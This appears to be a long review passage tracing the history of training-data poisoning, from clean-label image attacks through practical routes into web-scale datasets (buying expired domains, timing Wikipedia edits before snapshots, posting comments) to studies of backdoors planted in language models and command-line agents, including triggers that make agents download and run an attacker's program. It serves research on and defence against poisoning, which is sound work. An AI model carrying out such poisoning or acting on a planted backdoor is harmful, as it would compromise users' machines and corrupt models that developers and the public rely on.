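A year later, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers could poison a network without false labels. The attack made a network misclassify one particular image, for example calling a certain aeroplane a frog, by adding pictures to the training data that a person would correctly label as frogs. The paper presented such "clean-label" attacks as a new type.

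An image classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers, or features, and then draws a boundary between the classes in the space of those features. Two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. Shafahi's team searched for a poisoned image p that satisfies

p = argmin over x of ‖F(x) − F(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here F(x) stands for the features of image x, t is the target (the aeroplane) and b is an ordinary picture of a frog. The first term gives the poisoned image features like the aeroplane's, the second keeps it looking like the frog, and β sets the balance between them. Training the network to classify this image as a frog moves its decision boundary, and the aeroplane can end up on the frog side too because its features are so similar.

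The method worked best when the victim reused an existing network and trained only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a network that classified images as dogs or fish, using 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Koh and Liang's 2017 attack had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi's team acknowledged that the perfect score partly reflects a setting that was easy for the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit any set of labels.

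Training every layer made the attack much harder, because the network changed its features to separate the poisoned frog from the aeroplane. A single poisoned image no longer worked, and the team needed about 50, each with a faint overlay of the target, to make the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

Researchers then relaxed the remaining conditions. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed poison for attackers who do not know the victim's network. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. The attack required predicting how a change in the poison would change the trained model, a problem Biggio's team had solved for SVMs. An exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, but an approximation was good enough.

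The red herrings of 2006 also relied on correct labels, but the attacker had to plant extra bytes in a worm and later change the worm. The work on images showed that the alterations can be too small for a person to notice and that the attacker does not need to change the target.

Shafahi and colleagues cite an even closer precedent, the SpamBayes paper. They describe a retailer who emails people inside an organisation to poison its spam filter so that it blocks a competitor's email. This is essentially the focused attack on SpamBayes, but they cite the paper as an example of classical attacks that reduce accuracy indiscriminately.

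They made better use of the work on defences. They argued that their attack would get past defences that measure each example's effect on performance, because it barely changes overall accuracy. They cited the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues, whose tests of RONI on focused attacks support this argument.

### The return of the word "delusive"

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) used the older word "delusive" for correctly labelled poison. They credited the idea to earlier work and claimed only a new mathematical formulation and a defence.

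Newsome's attacker, however, wanted to get a worm through or block certain legitimate traffic, while Tao's wants the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible on all inputs. Tao's attacker can also alter every training example slightly, whereas Shafahi's team added about 50 images to get one image misclassified. If every example is poisoned, sanitization is useless even when it identifies the poison perfectly, because removing it leaves nothing to train on.

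Tao and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps the poisoned examples. Adversarial training fits a model to the worst version of each example within a small distance ε, instead of to the example itself. It was already a standard defence against altered inputs at the time of use. Their argument for using it against poison is short:

1. The attacker moves each training example by at most ε, so the clean version lies within ε of the poisoned one.
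2. Adversarial training reduces the model's loss on the worst point within ε of the poisoned example.
3. The loss on the clean version can't be greater than the loss on that worst point, so the model's average loss on clean data is no greater than its adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

One of their models shows why small alterations can do so much damage. Each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average +0.01 and −0.01. All vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 reverses its relationship with the class. The best classifier for the altered data is right on only 9% of clean inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 84%, and in this model adversarial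 training leads to that classifier.

Like the exploit analysis that Newsome's team favoured in 2006, this defence stops the learner from relying on features that an attacker can easily change. If the defender sets ε below the attacker's limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and if ε is much too high, the bound may be too loose to help. In experiments with six attacks, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to poisoning, though it usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

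### What the reference lists record

Four of these papers show how much of the earlier literature reached general machine learning. The table gives the number of entries on the poisoning of detectors, signature generators and spam filters, including taxonomies and surveys from the same groups.

| Paper | Entries from the earlier literature | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | Barreno 2006 and 2010; Nelson 2008; Rubinstein 2009; Kloft and Laskov 2010 | 5 |
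| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Newsome 2006; Chung and Mok 2006 and 2007; Huang 2011 | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Barreno 2006 | 1 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, 2018 | Nelson 2008; Barreno 2010 | 2 |

None of the four works that Gu's team cited appears in the other lists. *Paragraph*, the 2006 paper on red herrings, is therefore cited only once, and the deliberate-noise attack on Polygraph, the 2008 attack on PCA and Cretu's work on sanitization do not appear in any list. Each team seems to have known a different part of the literature.

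But a missing citation does not prove ignorance. Dawn Song co-wrote both *Paragraph* and the 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues, whose 74 references do not include *Paragraph*. The team may have thought it irrelevant to neural networks or had other work to discuss.

A citation also does not prove that anyone used the work. Gu and colleagues summarise *Paragraph* in one sentence, call Polygraph a virus detector, and do not mention the resemblance between red herrings and triggers. Chen and colleagues credit Biggio with the attack on SVMs but cite a different paper of his, on biometric systems.

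Researchers could also find the older work through surveys. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back more than ten years, to "pioneering, earlier work on the security of non-deep learning algorithms". Biggio and Roli wrote it partly to connect that work with research on deep networks and to correct common misconceptions.

Some recent work on language models still starts the history of poisoning after the 2000s detectors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) begins with the 2012 attack on SVMs and continues with the 2017 and 2018 papers by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang. Its review of related work cites robust statistics from as early as 1964 but no detector papers. This one paper may not be typical of research on language models, and it is indirectly linked to the detectors because Steinhardt's team cited both Cretu and Barreno.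 Souly and colleagues have a similar link through Chen's paper, which cites the 2006 taxonomy.

Halder and colleagues study how a model's general performance declines as the poison rate rises. Nelson's team had measured the same kind of decline in a spam filter in 2008, so the starting date matters more here than it would for a paper on backdoors.

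## 2021–2026: Getting poison into web-scale training data

Attackers in the 2000s rarely had trouble reaching the training data, because systems such as Autograph and SpamBayes learned from what strangers sent them. Honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, also recorded whatever reached them. In later work on backdoors, researchers mostly put the poison into the training set themselves and measured its effect. When developers began training models on billions of web pages and images that nobody had picked by hand, it became pressing to know whether an outsider could poison the data too.

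### Images and captions from the web

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn from captioned images. These models contain two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training brings the two lists closer together when the image and caption belong together. To classify a picture, a user compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and takes the closest match. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs.

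To make a model mistake one picture for a basketball, for example, Carlini and Terzis added copies of the picture to the training data with various captions that mentioned basketballs. They varied the captions because, with only one, training could have moved the caption's embedding towards the picture's and left the picture's embedding where it was.

The targeted attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, but only 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million, although the poison rate was 0.0001% in both cases. A backdoor took a hundred times as much poison. With 300 images carrying a small chequered patch, or 0.01% of the data, it succeeded about 50% of the time. The backdoor has to work on any picture that carries the patch, whereas the targeted attack has to work on only one picture.

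At the poison rates used in earlier attacks on classifiers, an attacker would have had to alter an estimated one million of CLIP's images. Dataset builders automatically removed duplicate images to improve quality, not to stop poisoning, and tiny changes to an image or caption were enough to get past the check.

Carlini and Terzis wrote that they needed no new technical ideas. They cited the 2006 taxonomy for targeted poisoning, and Kloft and Laskov for poisoning systems that learn without labels. These citations link their paper directly to the work on detectors. They argued that a web-scale dataset probably had at least one hostile contributor, but they did not show how such a person would get data into it.

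### Buying expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a large literature simply assumes the attacker can modify the training data. They looked for ways an attacker could do so.

Publishers of large image datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive and legally risky. Each user then downloads the images, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. If a domain name has expired in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues counted the images on expired domains and worked out how many an attacker could control for $1,000:

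| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and an attacker could already buy 0.1% of it for under $1,000 on the day it was released.

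An attacker who buys domains can change the images but not the captions, much as a spammer writes a message and the recipient decides its label. Unlike the spammer, who gets only one label, the attacker can search millions of captions for suitable ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The trained model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because they trained one model and tried ten target classes. In a second test, an image filter classified a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

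They also checked whether people still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted only visitors that requested at least 90% of the images on those domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. In CC3M, one domain had changed both its owner and its images, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They also examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. They no longer had the original LAION images, only numerical summaries of them, so they might have missed subtle changes.

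Dataset publishers can fix this by including a cryptographic hash of each image with its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Anyone downloading the dataset can then discard every image that no longer matches its hash. Six datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to the most popular download tool.

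Checking images against their original hashes discards a lot of usable data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 versions. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had only been resized or re-encoded, to stop an attack that nobody had found in use. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which presents a defence against backdoors in models like CLIP, acknowledges that poisoning CC3M is practical but assumes that a copy from January 2022 is clean.

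A hash shows that an image has not changed since the publisher recorded the hash, but it gives no protection if the image was already poisoned. Autograph's handshake has similar limits.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second attack by Carlini and colleagues needs to control a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently.

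Twice a month, Wikipedia takes nearly a day to copy its English articles in a fixed order. The copying speed hardly varies, so an attacker can predict when an article will be copied from how long the last run took to reach it. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. After allowing for uncertainty about the true copying times, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the snapshot on average. About 32% of the edits that editors later reversed had lasted more than an hour.

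They combined the two distributions and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of these Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. The team made no edits, and they expected edit limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. An attacker who wanted to poison only a few articles could try again each time an edit was reverted.

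They suggested two repairs:

- Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit.
- Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The share of bad edits caught would rise from 50% after five minutes to 90% after a day, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

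Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either repair.

A patient attacker could get around a delay, because an edit that looks correct to human readers can remain in place however long the delay is. A patient attacker could likewise get around Polygraph's use of weeks-old innocuous traffic.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

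Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a published pretraining dataset. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. At least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 used Common Crawl data for training, according to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*. Carlini and colleagues thought that Common Crawl would be harder to protect than Wikipedia because it has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators to reverse bad edits.

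Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts text in the comment sections of many unrelated websites. The attacker owns none of the sites and does not know which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that poison placed this way reaches the final dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

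P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(filters keep the page)

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with short questions and answers, then ran a standard program for extracting readable text, which kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. For the third, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages. Language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the pages.

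The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and to get that many into the final dataset an attacker would have to try 250/0.00134 pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | | 186,000 |
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 6,320 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,550 |
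| Filters keep the page | 5.5% | 250 |

At 0.15%, the first figure falls to about 167,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who already had a list of pages that accept comments would need to make only about 6,300 posts.

The attack is also harder because a page that shows comments may not accept new ones from strangers. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (23%) allowed posting without an account. If the same proportion held for the 3.4%, an attacker unwilling to create accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages. The sample also consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already collected. A new comment matters only if the crawler returns to the page after it is posted, and the formula doesn't account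 for this.

Graf and colleagues simulated the insertions instead of posting on live sites, to avoid harming the websites and their users. In a separate test, they set up their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, using default settings that allowed anonymous posting. Their automated comments went through and survived extraction. A real site may have moderators, posting limits or bot protection that can't be seen in an archived page. The 71.9% and 5.5% therefore measure what happens to a comment once it is on a page, while the 3.4% is closer to an upper limit on the pages where an attacker could put one.

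The poison had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages survived, compared with 5.5% after the insertions. The filters assess a whole page, and the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. This may also explain why survival did not increase significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

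They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents after it. Filtering removes most pages, so the poison's share of the finished dataset would be higher than 0.13%. But reaching that share would require posting a comment on every page that accepts comments.

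These figures are for English text and one set of filters. Other developers may use different crawlers, or have a language model rewrite the pages, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on such comments and found that the comments shifted the models' preferences.

### Why advertisements did not work

Advertising networks also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, and Graf and colleagues tested this route with the same method. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, so it misses the advertisements that a script chooses and loads when someone opens the page. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

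Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser. In 75.9% of the slots, the advertisement appeared in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all topic links generated by Google or stray code, with nothing from advertisers. Advertising networks use separate frames to isolate advertisements from the page, which incidentally keeps their text out of training data. The result does not cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner places directly.

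*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes the same obstacle in a real influence operation. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, built websites that use scripts to load their articles. Common Crawl archived many of the pages, but the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

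### Content without control over selection

Attackers on the web are in much the same position as worm writers. They write the content, but a collector selects what to keep, so they need to predict what it will select. Scanning reliably got a worm's traffic into Autograph's pool of suspicious traffic. A published list of image URLs gives attackers similar certainty, and Wikipedia's snapshot schedule gives them somewhat less. Attackers who post comments can't be sure that any particular comment will be collected, so they post many.

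An attacker who posts poisoned comments also gets less feedback than the author of a worm that dropped its red herrings, who could find out when a new signature went live. The attacker may wait months for a model that might have been trained on the comments, and if the attack fails, can't easily find out whether the cause was the crawler, the filters or too little poison. If the filters are public, the attacker can test comments against them beforehand, but this covers only part of the process.

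Graf and colleagues modelled their attacker on social botnets and propaganda campaigns. Their reference list includes no work on the old detectors.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, the most widely discussed candidate has been the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model. The model's developers remove the network's sites from their training data. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. The researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming" were more cautious, writing of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda,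 aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Such text can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering. In an audit by NewsGuard, which assesses news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard as writing about "retrieved data". The German broadcaster NDR later found that chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, as reported in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Protesters against AI have also used search, once getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison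 groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

A chatbot's operator can exclude known sites from searches, but this doesn't remove their text from a trained model. A blocklist also missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), for which trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. It missed them because mainstream sites carried those narratives too.

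Some would-be poisoners have published material, but there is no evidence that a model trained on it. The organisers of Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, ask website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026) noted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that AI companies might easily filter out the faulty code.

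The Pravda network has got further. DFRLab found 37 of its English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Many developers use this archive, but each filters it before training. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched Nemotron, a dataset Nvidia had already filtered, for 306 domains linked to the network and counted about 29,000 documents. His list probably includes unrelated sites, since his counts for Common Crawl begin in 2013, a decade before the network's English site launched. He classed only 2.68% of the documents he found there as hardcore propaganda.

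DFRLab checked whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had trained on known articles by giving it their opening sentences and letting it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT and a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It could hardly have done this without training on the texts, though the copies may not have come from Common Crawl. DFRLab does not report testing whether either text changed the model's answers to ordinary questions.

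The same test failed on a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered out the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab could not test the Pravda articles properly because most appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

The largest documented case may not have been meant to poison a model. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated media with CulturaX, an open training dataset, and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of its Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete 3–10% of distinctive phrases from these media, a rate at least as high as for phrases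 from general web text.

Waight and colleagues also trained an existing model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. That figure does not show how many documents a state would need to put on the web, because the team gave the model the material directly, after its main training.

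## 2023–2026: How much poison a language model needs

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and planted several harmful behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used.

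Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given percentage was always the same amount of poison. They therefore could not check whether a percentage was the right measure of how much poison a model needs.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They tried each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each, which made 72 models in total.

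The poison planted the backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

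The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The table's last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if poison had to make up the same share of each model's training data as it did for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
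|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The number of documents needed may still grow slowly with model size. The team tried only three counts, and the final results show only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 for every model. It could therefore have more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest, though it can't have grown nearly as much as the training data, which increased 22-fold. The training curves narrow this range somewhat. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to work at about the same stage of training at every model size, and so after about the same number of poisoned documents.

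Model size and dataset size also grew together in most of these runs. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only for the smaller models and over a fourfold range of dataset size.

The comments in the inclusion estimate by Graf and colleagues averaged 38 words, so 250 of them would hold only about 3% as many tokens as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues did not pretrain a model on poison that short, and an attacker who posts comments may need more than 250.

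### What sets the number

The figure of 250 comes from experiments with one behaviour and one way of training. In a second set of experiments, the team taught a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

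The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on how they were distributed across batches. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. When poison made up a large part of each poisoned batch, the attack required more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and examples in the same batch contribute to only one. When batches consisted entirely of poison, the backdoor worked well after four of them, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. The result was the same whether the model had already trained on 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

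A real attacker's poisoned documents would rarely land in the same batch, so packing them together is mainly a problem in experiments. But the effect of packing shows that "a constant number" means constant as the clean data grow, with the rest of training held fixed.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that already follows instructions, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

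attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one can't reliably predict results for much larger datasets.

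They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An outside attacker doesn't control the learning rate and usually won't know it.

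### What later clean training removes

Developers train a model further before they release it, and a backdoor is of little use to an attacker if that training removes it. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues followed the poison with at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule.

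Training on clean data after the poisoning also made one backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. They soon stopped doing so, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. Poison may therefore be harder to discover when it arrives early in pretraining than when it arrives late.

Fine-tuning against the planted behaviour weakened it much more. The team trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The test was easy for the defender, who knew which behaviour to train against.

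The 72 pretrained models had no such training, so the result for 250 documents does not show that the backdoor would remain in a model released to users. Zhang's team had found that backdoors causing gibberish output outlasted later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

### Backdoors in agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed poison through a complete training pipeline. The models were command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by writing commands for the computer to run. The poison was meant to make them download and run an attacker's program, which would give the attacker access to the user's machine.

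Models of three sizes were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through instruction tuning, preference tuning and, finally, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to command-line tasks. The data used after pretraining were all clean.

The team tested two triggers. One was a kind of file path that can turn up naturally in a user's request, and the other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. They gave each agent about 1,000 prompts, 32 times each. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

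| Parameters | Path: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Path: success per try | Rare string: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Rare string: success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The 32-try figures make the attack look stronger than it is on a single request. Hu and colleagues defend them by arguing that an agent in real use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument assumes the attack is equally likely to succeed on every prompt, which doesn't seem to be true. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of prompts would have produced a success within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The backdoor must have worked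 fairly often on some prompts and almost never on the rest.

For the path trigger, the average success rate rose with model size, although the ranges for the two smaller models overlapped. At 1.7 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single run at that size would have provided almost no evidence.

Later training did not remove the backdoor and even seems to have made it more apparent. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on 30% of prompts after pretraining and on 92% after instruction tuning, and it stayed near that level to the end. The team attributes the lower early rate to the test's conversation format, which the pretrained model had not yet learned. A developer checking for the backdoor right after pretraining could have missed it. Ordinary tests would not have helped, because the poisoned models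 performed as well as clean ones. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

These results came from the more effective of two kinds of poison document. The same quantity of the other kind produced an attack success rate on the largest model of 3.2% with the path and 0% with the rare string. The content of the poison mattered far more here than any plausible change in its amount.

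The headline figure also required about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the tokens. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, the attacker would have had to try to poison more than 370 million pages. In a run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. In another run with twenty times as much poison, it worked on only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise, because they trained only one model at each of the lower rates.

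Those 2,500 documents hold about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Running a particular command at the right moment is harder to learn than writing nonsense, and probably takes more examples. But the gibberish models had no later training, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference comes from the harder behaviour.

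The results from the agents also can't show whether the count or the rate of poison matters. All three sizes and the runs with less poison trained on the same number of tokens, so the count and the rate always changed together.

### Comments that favour one company

A propagandist may want to change a model's opinions without any trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They used three pairs of companies and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter. They tested the models on 20 new questions for each pair. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

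Clean models chose the attacker's company 52–55% of the time. With 0.1% poison, this rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Even 0.001% poison shifted the rate by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 points in the largest.

The experimenters set the amount as a rate, but their results allow a test of the count. A larger model trained on more data, so at the same rate it also saw more poison. At 0.001%, the smallest model saw 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest 520,000. The following pairs of models saw similar amounts of poison at rates that differ tenfold:

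| Model | Poison rate (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In the first and third pairs, the shift is nearly the same despite the difference in rate, but the second pair fits less well. Overall, the shift follows the amount of poison more closely than its share, at least until the shift levels off at about 20 points. These runs can't rule out that the larger models also learned more from each comment.

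Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of 2.6 points at 0.1% poison and almost as much, 2.3 points, at 0.001%. With so few questions, shifts of that size could easily be noise.

### Making the whole model worse

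Halder and colleagues looked at an attacker who wants to make a language model worse in general. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design that had trained on the same number of tokens, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

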